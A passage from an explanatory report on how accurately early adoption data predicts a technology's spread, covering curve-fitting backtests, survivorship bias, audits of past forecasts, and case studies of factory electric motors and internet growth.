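| 60% | +3% | -13% to +20% | +8% | -9% to +30% |
| 70% | -1% | -9% to +9% | +4% | -6% to +17% |
| 90% | -2% | -4% to +1% | -1% | -3% to +1% |

Parvin and co-authors conclude that both the logistic and Bass models are more likely to overestimate peak speed when the data end between 50% and 70% of the final level. Their figures clearly support this for the logistic model. For the Bass model, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, but the largest errors were overestimates. When the data ended at 50%, the worst Bass forecast was 266% too high and the worst logistic forecast was 286% too high, while no forecast from either model was more than 53% too low.

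Forecasts that predict adoption too late can still make these overestimates, because peak speed depends on the ceiling as well as the growth rate. On a logistic curve with growth rate k and ceiling L, peak speed is k × L / 4. If the true k is 0.4 and the true ceiling is 80%, adoption peaks at 8 percentage points a year. A forecaster who underestimated k at 0.35 but overestimated the ceiling at 100% would expect a peak of 8.75 points a year.

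The two studies' forecasts also start at very different stages of adoption. A logistic curve reaches its peak speed at half its ceiling, and a Bass curve reaches it slightly earlier. The data at Parvin and co-authors' earliest origin therefore already contained most of the run-up to the peak, whereas Wagenvoort's late forecasts relied on readings below 10% of the ceiling. The 120-technology forecasts made from 50%, where the two studies overlap, were also typically too high. Even with the peak so close, a quarter of the logistic fits in the American data overestimated it by more than 38%.

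### Which curve, and how many years of data

Forecasters have long looked for rules that would tell them which curve to use and when they have enough data. In *Technological Forecasting*, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam (1998) identified 29 models that earlier researchers had recommended and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They tested the models on simulated data and chose between them by how well each one fitted and how stable its estimates were. They found it easier to identify a class of suitable models than to pick the best one, and suggested combining forecasts from several models.

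Wagenvoort reports that Meade and Islam compared 22 S-curve formulas and found that whether a curve was symmetric mattered more than its exact formula. Model rankings can also reverse from one series to the next. Trappey and Wu found that an extended logistic curve, whose ceiling can change over time, gave the best forecasts for all four of their products, but Meade and Islam had found it the worst of three models on Swedish telephone data. Trappey and Wu attribute the difference to the Swedish data, which rose in nearly a straight line.

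Combining forecasts protects against choosing one very bad curve, but it can't correct an error that all the curves share, such as a ceiling that is far too high.

The best-known rules for how much data a forecast needs come from work on the Bass model. According to Mitra's (2019) review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovative Products Using the Bass Model*, Heeler and Hustad (1980) suggested at least ten years of annual data, and Srinivasan and Mason (1986) suggested at least eight for their own fitting method. Both studies also found that the estimates became stable only once the data included the peak in sales.

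The finding about the peak is more useful than the number of years. In the Bass model, sales peak just before half of the eventual buyers have bought, so a forecaster who waits for the peak misses most of the period when a forecast would be valuable. Ten years of data can also cover very different shares of a technology's growth. British ship tonnage took well over a century to level off, so ten annual readings from its early years would have covered only a small part of its growth. Hybrid corn took over most of Iowa's corn acreage in five years, so ten years of data would have left little to forecast.

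Mitra gives two examples from poorer countries where the rule fails. E-Choupal, a service for Indian farmers, reached the end of its market in seven years, so forecasters could not have had ten years of data in time. Sales of Grameenphone, a mobile phone service in Bangladesh, took off in their ninth year and peaked in their tenth, so a forecaster who waited for the take-off had one year left to predict the peak.

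### What the tests leave out

These tests cover only technologies that succeeded. To be among the 120, a technology had to come close to a ceiling, and the databases the team drew on already favoured successes. The results therefore exclude forecasts made from the first few years of failed technologies, however far off those forecasts would have been.

The team also removed the years in which adoption fell. Its software flagged a decline in 306 of the original 1,362 series, although on inspection some or all of the apparent decline in 80 of them was noise. As a result, the backtest excluded the most basic forecasting error, which is predicting growth for a technology that is about to shrink.

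Requiring five readings below 5% of the ceiling probably narrowed the sample further. It excluded technologies that passed 5% within a few years and those that nobody measured until they were common. The 68 technologies behind the factor of 2.5 therefore have unusually good early records. The results barely changed when the team put back the series it had removed for erratic data or for having no clear ceiling, which brought the sample to 154 technologies.

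The methods were also better than those most people use on a young series. The team chose the curve's shape by studying the full histories of the same 120 technologies, and based the prior on the typical range of past growth rates and noise. A forecaster in 1950 could not have done this for a technology of the time. When the team put the Bass model through the same procedure, its forecasts were much less accurate and far too low, though the team had not adapted the prior to it. Naive extrapolation uses no prior, so nothing prevents the widely scattered ceilings found in Wagenvoort's simulations.

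Wagenvoort and co-authors give one reason their errors might be too large, which is that many of the historical series contain measurement errors and cleaner data should be easier to forecast. They also accept that forecasts could be worse for technologies outside their sample. This second concern probably matters more for a new technology, since nobody can yet know whether it resembles the 120 in the sample.

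## How often does early growth fail to lead to wide use?

All 120 technologies in the backtest became established, so the backtest can't measure how often technologies with promising early growth fail to spread. Suppose 100 technologies have encouraging early figures and 40 of them later fade. Researchers who assemble adoption series decades afterwards will mostly find the 60 that lasted, because few people keep counting a product that has disappeared. Their dataset will contain few or no failures, although the true failure rate was 40%. Statisticians call this survivorship bias.

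Leaving out the technologies that failed also makes forecasts look more accurate. If half of the forecasts for the 60 survivors were within a factor of 2.5 of the outcome, as in the backtest from 5% of the ceiling, 30 would be that close. A forecaster who expected the 40 failures to keep growing would have missed by more than that on all of them, so only 30 forecasts in 100 would be within a factor of 2.5. Most forecasts would also be too high. If 30 of the forecasts for survivors were too high, again as in the backtest, adding the 40 failures would bring the total to 70 in 100.

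Survivorship bias also affects how we judge past forecasters. Paul Crabtree found that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. But people still read Wells, and forgotten books from the same period probably have worse records.

### Audits of published forecasts

Audits reduce this problem by scoring every prediction in a batch, famous or not. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely by the end of the century. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018)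 checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead, for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | The change had happened or was under way | More than half |
| Albright | 100 predictions from 1967 for the year 2000 | Eight judges rated it, on average, a good prediction that had come true | About 55% |
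| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 | The event happened close to the predicted date | 65% |

Wise found that technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and that predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

In Albright's audit, judges scored each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. An innovation that might still arrive scored 3, so being late counted as failure. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were accurate, but no other field exceeded 50%. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but acknowledges that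 their wording is ambiguous.

In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) argues that someone who extended past trends in 1966 would have expected far more change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics.

Mullins counted a forecast as correct if the event came no more than 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 37% were correct. The true failure rate may be higher, because Mullins could establish the outcome of only 57% of the usable forecasts, and evidence is probably scarcer for things that never happened.

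The scoring rule affects measured accuracy. In Albright's audit, 45% of the predictions in *The Year 2000* were accurate, compared with 38% of a smaller selection in Mullins's. If an event predicted in 1967 for the year 2000 happened in 1985, Mullins's rule counts the prediction as a failure, but Albright's judges could count it as a success.

Mullins also found that forecasts were equally likely to put an event too early or too late. This finding can cover only events that happened, because an event that never happened has no date to compare with the forecast.

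None of the audits separately assesses forecasts based on a few years of adoption figures. The predictions that Wise and Albright reviewed were mostly judgements about what would become possible. Kahn and Wiener listed "pervasive business use of computers" alongside human hibernation, which had no early adopters to count. Mullins counts the forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as correct, but not the forecast that they would be commonplace. A prediction can therefore count as correct in these audits even if hardly anyone uses the technology.

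In Mullins's data, quantitative trend analysis, the closest match to naive extrapolation, succeeded in 48% of 80 cases, compared with 16% of 61 forecasts from expert opinion. The subject matter may explain as much of this difference as the method does. The expert forecasts all came from one 1964 study by the research organization RAND, while the trend forecasts came from three documents, on space technology (68% successful), urban and rural populations (43%) and agriculture (20%). Urban populations also have long records, unlike a new product.

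### Technologies on Gartner's hype cycle

Since 1995 the research firm Gartner has published charts that place emerging technologies on a path it calls the hype cycle. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as the technology enters ordinary use. Gartner acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way". Its analysts choose the technologies before anyone knows the outcome, so the old charts include failures that later datasets would omit.

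The investor Michael Mullany reviewed past Hype Cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Among the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became ubiquitous, emergent computing disappeared from public attention, and speech recognition took decades longer to mature than people had expected.

The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full hype cycle. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If both figures describe the same technologies, about half entered the trough (20% of the total recovered and 30% did not). The overall failure rate would be 30% plus the share that failed without entering the trough, which the Economist didn't report.

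Other counts give lower success rates. Dahlen (2025) gives a rate of 31% for technologies that reach the peak, in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, and 18% for all technologies on the charts, in *The Fog of Technology*. Neither article explains how Dahlen decided that a technology had reached wide use, so both are weaker evidence than the Economist's estimate.

All these counts rely on Gartner's charts, which show expectations, not numbers of users. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the Economist that "vibe-based data" of this kind can't support definite conclusions. The charts also favour technologies that attract publicity, while according to the Economist, cloud computing and solar power spread without a boom and bust.

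Timing also makes failures hard to count. Dahlen reports that successful technologies take more than seven years on average to get from the peak to mainstream adoption, but that a typical technology stays on the charts for only a year and a half. Researchers therefore have to trace what happened to it after it left the charts. A count that treats every technology still on its way to mainstream adoption as a failure will overstate the failure rate.

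### The years before take-off

Early figures can also make a future success look like a failure. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied the take-off of new household products, the point at which slow sales growth gives way to a jump. They identified it by comparing each year's percentage growth with a threshold that is higher when sales are small.

Sixteen products introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch. By then, their prices had fallen to 63% of the original level on average, but they had reached only 1.7% of their market. Products launched before the war took 18 years to take off. Sales rose by more than 400% on average at take-off.

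Extrapolating early sales by constant gains or constant percentage growth cannot predict a sudden jump. Suppose a product sells 20,000 units in its first year, then 22,000, 24,000 and 26,000. Both methods forecast about 28,000 for the fifth year. If sales instead rise by 400%, they reach 130,000, more than four times the forecast. Golder and Tellis found that managers' sales forecasts tended to show linear growth, so managers often made this kind of error.

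The backtest of 120 technologies began too late to capture many of these errors. Its earliest forecasts start when a technology has reached 5% of its eventual ceiling, but take-off typically happens when a product has reached 1.7% of its market. If the product eventually reaches more than 34% of its market, that take-off comes before the earliest forecasts.

Golder and Tellis built a model that predicted the year of take-off from prices, market penetration and the year of launch. Its average expected error was 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years when forecasting one year ahead. The model is useful for predicting when a successful product will take off, but not whether a given product will. A product with five years of flat sales might be a year from take-off or about to leave the market. According to *Take-off Disruption*, a set of marketing research notes, the sample included 11 products that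 diffusion researchers usually study. Well-studied products are more likely to be successes.

The six-year average doesn't apply everywhere either. In *Global Takeoff of New Products*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2008) studied 16 products in 31 countries and found that the time to take-off varied substantially with the country, the type of product and the period. Take-off was fastest in Japan and Norway.

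### Dips after an early peak

Sales sometimes fall sharply after take-off and recover years later, a pattern that marketing researchers call a saddle. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, explained it by dividing buyers into an early market and a main market. If early buyers have little influence on people in the main market, sales to the early market can peak and decline before sales to the main market take off. In their simulations, more than half of new products had a saddle when communication between the two markets was weak, but fewer than 5% did when it was nearly as strong as communication within each market.

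Goldenberg and co-authors found a saddle, a fall in sales followed by a recovery, in up to half of 32 US consumer electronics products, according to *Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2011). They counted a fall only if it lasted at least two years and sales later rose above the first peak. The fall had to be at least 20% under their strict definition and at least 10% under their looser one. Because both definitions require a recovery, this share doesn't show how many products fell and never recovered.

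*Blazing Saddles*, by Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, found the pattern in a larger share of a smaller sample. Of the seven products tested, all but cell phones had a clear saddle of at least a year. The paper's two-market model reproduced the drop in sales for personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. For CD players and answering machines it produced only a delay in adoption, so weak communication between markets may not explain every dip.

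Chandrasekaran and Tellis looked for dips in sales of 10 products across 19 countries. They counted any fall after take-off of at least 10% that lasted two years or more, whether or not sales had recovered. They found 148 cases out of at most 190 combinations of product and country. On average the dip began nine years after take-off, when the product had reached 30% of its market. Sales fell by 29% at the lowest point and took eight years to return to their earlier peak.

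A temporary dip in sales, or saddle, can look like failure at the time because sales up to that point are the same whether or not they later recover. Suppose yearly sales climb to 100,000 and then fall to 85,000 and 71,000. Extending the average fall of 14,500 a year takes sales to zero in about five years. In the average saddle, sales would pass 100,000 again a few years after that. A five-year backtest starting from these figures would count the forecast as misleading, although the same forecast could have been right for a product whose sales never recovered.

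Fitting an S-curve doesn't solve the problem. A logistic curve rises fastest when adoption reaches half its ceiling, so if sales are mostly first purchases and peak when 30% of the market owns the product, the curve implies a ceiling of about 60%. A forecaster who mistakes a temporary dip in sales for the decline after the peak can therefore underestimate the ceiling, even with far more data than is available for most new technologies.

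The cause of a dip gives some clues about whether it will last. German dishwasher sales peaked in 1973 and fell in 1974, when the economy contracted. Chandrasekaran and Tellis found that recessions helped explain dips in kitchen and laundry products, while gaps between groups of buyers helped explain dips in information and entertainment products. For both kinds of product, dips were also more likely during important technological change, when buyers may wait for a better version. But a failing product can also lose sales in a recession, so sales may not recover even when a temporary cause has been identified.

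Chandrasekaran and Tellis warn that managers who expect growth to continue may build too much capacity, while those who mistake a dip for a permanent decline may lay off staff and then be unable to meet demand when it returns.

### People who stop using a technology

A count of everyone who has ever adopted a technology never falls, so it can make the technology seem successful after most users have left. The Bass model also has no term for users leaving.

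Consider an invented subscription service. Each year 30% of the previous year's users leave, and new sign-ups rise at first and then fall.

| Year | New sign-ups | People who have ever signed up | Current users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 38,900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 37,200 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 65,000 | 31,100 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 68,000 | 24,700 |

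The service has lost more than a third of its users since year 3, but the third column still looks like the S-curve of a successful service approaching a ceiling of about 70,000. The early figures show little sign of this loss because new users have had little time to leave. In year 2 the two counts differ by only 10%, but by year 6 only 36% of the people who ever signed up still use the service.

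Abandonment can also stop growth while many potential customers remain. If the service gained 10,000 users every year and lost 30% of its existing ones, it would level off at about 33,000 users (10,000 / 0.3), when as many people leave as join. If it lost 15% a year instead, it would level off at about 67,000. Forecasters therefore need to know both how many people join and how many leave, which a single series of total users doesn't show.

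Surveys of current use can show a decline when users quit, as the Census Bureau's can because it asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. A forecaster who has only cumulative sign-ups or purchases needs separate evidence of how many people still use the technology.

### What failure rate the evidence supports

The failure rates run from about 55% in Albright's audit to 82% in Dahlen's count of all the technologies on Gartner's charts, but they can't be averaged because they measure different things. The audits report the share of scorable predictions that failed, including predictions of things nobody had yet built. Dahlen's counts give the share of technologies on the charts, or at the peak, that haven't reached wide use. The Economist's figure of six in ten applies only to technologies that have already fallen out of favour. The research on take-off and dips uses actual sales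 figures, but it leaves out products that failed before reaching a mass market.

A forecaster with a rising adoption series needs to know how many of all the technologies whose use was growing at a similar early stage failed to reach wide use. None of these studies calculates that rate. To do so, researchers would have to record every such technology when its figures first appeared and follow each one, including those whose makers later withdrew them. Chandrasekaran and Tellis's statistical method for dips would suit this work because it estimates both the share of cases that will never experience an event and how soon the others will. Applied to all new products instead of only those that had taken off, it could separate slow starters from permanent failures.

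The available evidence suggests that failure is common but does not establish a precise rate. The Economist's estimates imply a rate of 30%, which leaves out technologies that failed without entering the trough. Even if only 30% of technologies with similar early figures failed, and forecasters expected all of those to keep growing, only about 35% of all forecasts would be within a factor of 2.5, compared with half of the forecasts for technologies that succeeded. At the 69% failure rate implied by Dahlen's count from the peak, the share would be about 15%.

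## What would early figures have predicted for electricity and the internet?

Electricity and the internet both reached most of the people and firms that could use them, so forecasters who predicted growth from the early figures were right about the direction. But those figures were a poor guide to how widely each technology would be adopted and when. Electricity's main economic effect came decades after the first motors, and forecasters could not have predicted its date from the adoption figures.

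### Electric motors in American factories

American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the horsepower of those motors at ten-year intervals, along with that of the steam engines, water wheels and other equipment that drove machines directly. The table shows the motors' share of the total, with constant-gain and constant-growth projections from each of the first two decades.

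| Year | Actual share | Constant gain, from 1889–1899 | Constant growth, from 1889–1899 | Constant gain, from 1899–1909 | Constant growth, from 1899–1909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | | | | |
| 1899 | 4.8% | | | | |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 9% | 85% | | |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 14% | 1,497% | 45% | 126% |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 18% | 26,000% | 64% | 647% |

The constant-gains projection made in 1899 was too low by a factor of 2.6 in 1909, and the constant-growth projection was too high by a factor of 3.4. A constant-gains projection made in 1909 would have been much better, off by a factor of only about 1.2 in both 1919 and 1929. By then motors had entered the steep middle part of their S-curve, which is close to a straight line. Constant growth still failed, because its projected share passed 100% in 1917, when motors supplied about half of the capacity.

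Ten-year data are too sparse for the simple test described earlier, which uses five readings to forecast five years ahead. *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, by Atack and Bateman, adds readings for 1904 and 1914. Atack and Bateman count total power slightly differently, so their shares are up to four points higher than Devine's. In their figures, the motors' share rose from 0.25% in 1889 to 39% in 1914. Continuing the average yearly gain in percentage points gives 47% for 1919, while continuing the average yearly growth rate gives 107%. The actual share was 55%. The constant-growth forecast passes the test because it is off by a factor of 1.94, even though a share can't exceed 100%.

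An S-curve fitted to the early readings gives a ceiling that is far too low. The logistic curve through the 1889, 1899 and 1909 readings levels off at 31%. The motors' share grew almost eighteenfold in the first decade and only fivefold in the second, and the curve can fit so sharp a slowdown only with a low ceiling. The ceiling is 64% with the 1899, 1909 and 1919 readings, and 96% with those for 1909, 1919 and 1929. The share reached 86% in 1939 in Devine's figures, and Atack and Bateman put it at 85% in 1954 and 84% in 1962, so the true ceiling was around 85%.

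A forecaster in 1909 would have done better by assuming that nearly all factory power would become electric. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the 1899 and 1909 readings, gives 68% for 1919 and 93% for 1929, which are 1.3 and 1.2 times the actual shares. But the forecaster would have needed a reason to expect a ceiling near 100%, since the readings pointed to one of 31%.

### Why productivity waited until the 1920s

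In 1919, more than half of factory horsepower was electric, but manufacturing productivity growth had not sped up. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives indexes of output per hour worked and per unit of capital, both set at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Motors' share of horsepower | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 167 | 59 |
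| 1919 | 53.1% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.1% a year between 1909 and 1919, and by about 5.6% a year over the next decade. Extending the 1909–1919 trend would have given a forecast of 207 for the output-per-hour index in 1929, but it reached 322. The same method would have given a fall in output per unit of capital from 49 to 38, but it rose to 75.

Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they changed little else. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts down to rows of machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The earliest electrified factories replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, belts and rows of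 machines.

That change saved some fuel, but fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Devine reports that factories typically cut their coal use by 20% to 25% when they went further and used separate motors for groups of machines. Even at the top of both ranges, this saved less than 1% of total cost.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Managers could then arrange machines in the order work moved through the factory, instead of lining them up under a shaft. Removing the overhead shafts also let them install travelling cranes, improve the lighting and add new buildings without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers.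 These reports came from early users speaking to other engineers, so they may overstate the gains a typical factory could expect.

To get these gains, owners had to replace much more than the engine:

- Toolmakers had built their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend.
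- Many factories had to generate their own electricity. In 1909, on-site plants supplied 64% of the motor capacity in factories. By 1919, utilities supplied 57%.
- Few owners would scrap working equipment early, so unit drive spread mostly through new factories.

A factory counted as electrified even if it used one big motor to turn its old shafts, as a Maine shoe factory still did in 1962. Horsepower was also an imperfect measure of use. A motor that drove a single machine had to be strong enough for that machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the average load of its group. According to Devine, unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, needed five to seven times as much motor capacity to run the same machines. When a factory moved from shared to individual motors, its electric horsepower could rise severalfold even if it did no more work.

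Devine's explanation rests mainly on timing and on what engineers wrote at the time. But Devine's earlier study also describes another change, the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, which reached maturity at about the same time as productivity growth sped up. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926. Manufacturers who electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those who didn't, which supports the view that electricity helped. The study also links delays in adoption to electricity transmission and finance, so part of the national delay may have come from waiting for power lines and loans, as well as from rebuilding factories.

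### What engineers at the time expected

Engineers argued about unit drive for decades, and many correctly predicted where it would lead. In 1895, some already held what Crocker's report called "the extreme view", that every tool should have its own motor, but most of their colleagues advised against it except for the largest machines. By 1904, most observers expected unit drive to eventually take over nearly all large tools. One engineer, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that it would soon reach even very small machines.

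Dunn and others predicted the direction of change correctly, but what they expected "soon" took about twenty years. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to say which method was better without knowing a factory's operating conditions, though individual motors seemed to predominate in new installations. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common method only in the years around the end of the First World War and the 1920s. Dunn and others had also judged the motor by what it could do in a well-designed workshop, and existing factories took much longer to change.

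The logistic curve available in 1909 put the ceiling for electric motors' share at 31%, but the share levelled off at about 85%. A constant growth rate implied that all of industry would be electrified by 1917, but motors reached half only around then. Extending the gains of 1899–1909 at a constant pace gave dates three to six years too late. Every projection of the motors' share got the direction right, but a 1919 projection of capital productivity got it wrong.

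### Counting computers on the internet

Before anyone had reliable counts of internet users, researchers counted hosts, which are machines with an internet address. *E-Market Infrastructure Planning and Internet Growth* (Samaddar, Nargundkar and Chatterjee, 2002) lists quarterly host counts from late 1981 to early 2001. The table shows the results of the simple test on two stretches of that series, using five yearly readings from each.

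| Readings used | Date forecast | Constant gain | Constant growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1981 to late 1985 | Late 1990 | 4,100 | 30,500 | 313,000 |
| Early 1990 to early 1994 | Early 1999 | 4.7 million | 45.6 million | 43.2 million |

Forecasts that assume constant growth usually end too high, but the projection from the 1981–1985 internet host counts was ten times too low. The number of hosts had been growing by about 73% a year, then grew faster, including a fivefold jump during 1987. Some of that jump may come from a change in how hosts were counted. Shuster (1998) warns in *Diffusion of Network Innovation*, an MIT thesis, that the counting method changed in about 1988, making growth rates from different periods inconsistent. The projection's error in timing was much smaller than its error in level, since the count passed 30,500 in 1988, less than three years earlier than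 forecast.

The projection from 1990–1994 was only 5% too high after five years, but by early 2001 it was too high by a factor of 1.4. By mid-2006 it would have required more than the 4.3 billion addresses that the internet's addressing system then allowed.

Rai, Ravichandran and Samaddar (1998) had earlier reached a similar view. They fitted exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves to internet host counts up to January 1994. The exponential fitted best, but they rightly warned that it would eventually overestimate the internet's growth.

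S-curves fitted a few years later put the ceiling much too low. Shuster fitted a logistic curve to counts of internet hosts up to 1998 and concluded that the number would level off at about 39 million early in the 21st century. The survey count was already 43 million in early 1999. Shuster had suggested that a slowdown might reflect the growth of private company networks, whose machines the surveys couldn't see, so the forecast covered only visible hosts, not the internet's overall importance.

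Samaddar and colleagues fitted all three curves to 70 quarterly readings ending in early 1999 and held back the last eight to test the curves.

| Curve | Share of variation explained | Ceiling (hosts) | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 99.81% | 101 million | mid-1999 |
| Gompertz | 99.77% | 2.6 billion | early 2012 |
| Exponential | 88.89% | none | none |

The logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the Gompertz, but their ceilings differed by a factor of 26. The actual count passed the logistic ceiling at the end of 2000. Like the early fits that Sandberg and colleagues described, the logistic curve placed the inflection point close to the time of the fit. Samaddar and colleagues chose the Gompertz because it best predicted the readings held back from fitting, and they announced that a limit to the internet's size was in sight. Two years of good forecasts were little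 reason to trust a ceiling 24 times the latest count.

They rejected the exponential curve because it gave about 410 million hosts for early 2001, when the actual number was 110 million. That test was harsher than necessary because their formula had no adjustable growth multiplier, so the fitted curve started at 1.7 million hosts in 1981, when the actual number was 218. An exponential curve through the 1990 and 1994 readings gives 153 million for early 2001, which is also too high but much closer.

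### Forecasts of internet users

User numbers were harder to measure, and forecasters sometimes borrowed a growth rate from one series and applied it to another. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions includes one from Richard Civille, who directed the Center for Civic Networking. Civille started with 29.9 million people who used networked information services at home or at work, applied the internet's 81% growth rate for two years, and got 96.9 million users by October 1995. Civille admitted that such numbers might seem impossibly high, and the forecast was indeed far too high. Andrés, Cuberes and colleagues (2010) put American internet users at 22% of the population, or about 60 million people, in 1997, two years after Civille's date. The starting group also included people who used networked services other than the internet, and there was no reason to expect those services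 to grow at the internet's pace.

Anthony Rutkowski, who directed the Internet Society, made a looser forecast in 1995, also in Elon University's collection. The number of internet hosts had doubled every year since 1988, reaching nearly 5 million, and he expected that at this rate the "citizens of cyberspace" would outnumber all but the largest nations within two years. Two more doublings would have given about 20 million hosts in early 1997. The actual count was 16 million, so the growth rate had held up fairly well. Nobody could check the claim about citizens, because nobody knew how many people used each host.

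The American user figures also allow a longer test. Andrés and colleagues put internet users at 0.8% of the population in 1990, 22% in 1997 and 63% in 2004. Repeating the gain of the first seven years gives 43% for 2004, too low by a factor of 1.5. Repeating the percentage growth of those years passes 100% in 2000 and reaches 605% by 2004. A logistic curve through all three figures levels off at 66%, only three points above the 2004 figure. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026), from the organization that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, places most developed economies well past the "late majority" stage of adoption. That stage conventionally ends at 84% of the population, so if the United States is typical, a 66% ceiling was much too low.

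Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, reached a similar conclusion for the world by treating internet use as natural growth under competition, the idea behind the logistic curve. The share of people online was 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, and growth seemed to be slowing everywhere. Modis concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth in the rest of the world would have to wait a couple of decades.

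Survey evidence from that period gave the same impression. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing* reported that the online population had grown by 5% in 2005, after 20% in 2004. But Ipsos surveyed twelve leading markets, where many potential users were already online, and largely missed the countries with the most room to grow.

Growth outside the United States and Europe came much sooner than Modis expected. Applied to 2005 populations, Modis's percentages give about a billion users. Neokosmidis, Avaritsiotis and colleagues (2015) give almost 3 billion for the end of 2014. Even if every American and European was online by then, about 30% of people elsewhere must have been too, up from 8% nine years earlier. APNIC now puts the total at about 6 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, which by the same calculation means that at least two-thirds of people outside the United States and Europe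 are online.

Modis's mistake came partly from how users were grouped. Growth was slowing in the rich countries that had supplied most of the early users, but a curve fitted to those users was little help in predicting growth among people who did not yet have a connection. Modis did expect new phases of growth from poorer countries, but got their size and timing wrong.

### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

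In the late 1990s, company executives and officials often said that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every hundred days. Doubling every hundred days would multiply traffic by about 12.6 each year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, showed in a series of papers that traffic was in fact roughly doubling each year.

The rapid growth rate for internet traffic in a US Commerce Department report had been accurate only for a short time. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999) describes traffic that doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, and then went back to doubling each year. It traces the department's figure to a study whose data stopped at the end of 1996, just as the surge was ending. The figure was out of date when the department published it, and people went on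 using it for years.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* names some of the people who repeated this claim. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and argued that the supply of optical fibre could not keep up. In March 2000 the head of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, although the exchange's statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

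The traffic estimates in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) show how much a forecast depended on the years it was based on. The table compares monthly traffic on US backbones, the main long-distance links, with what constant growth at the 1990–1994 rate and at the 1994–1996 rate would have produced. Traffic is in terabytes (trillions of bytes).

| December | Actual | Growth rate of 1990–1994 | Growth rate of 1994–1996 |
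|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 66 | |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 270 | 138,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1,070 | 12.7 million |

A forecast of internet traffic in December 2000 based on growth from 1990 to 1994 would have been too low by a factor of between 19 and 33. One based on the next two years would have been too high by a factor of between 360 and 635, so the more recent data would have produced the larger error. Both forecasts would have used accurate figures. Traffic later returned to its 1990–1994 growth rate, but the forecast based on that rate would still have been too low because the surge had permanently raised the level of traffic.

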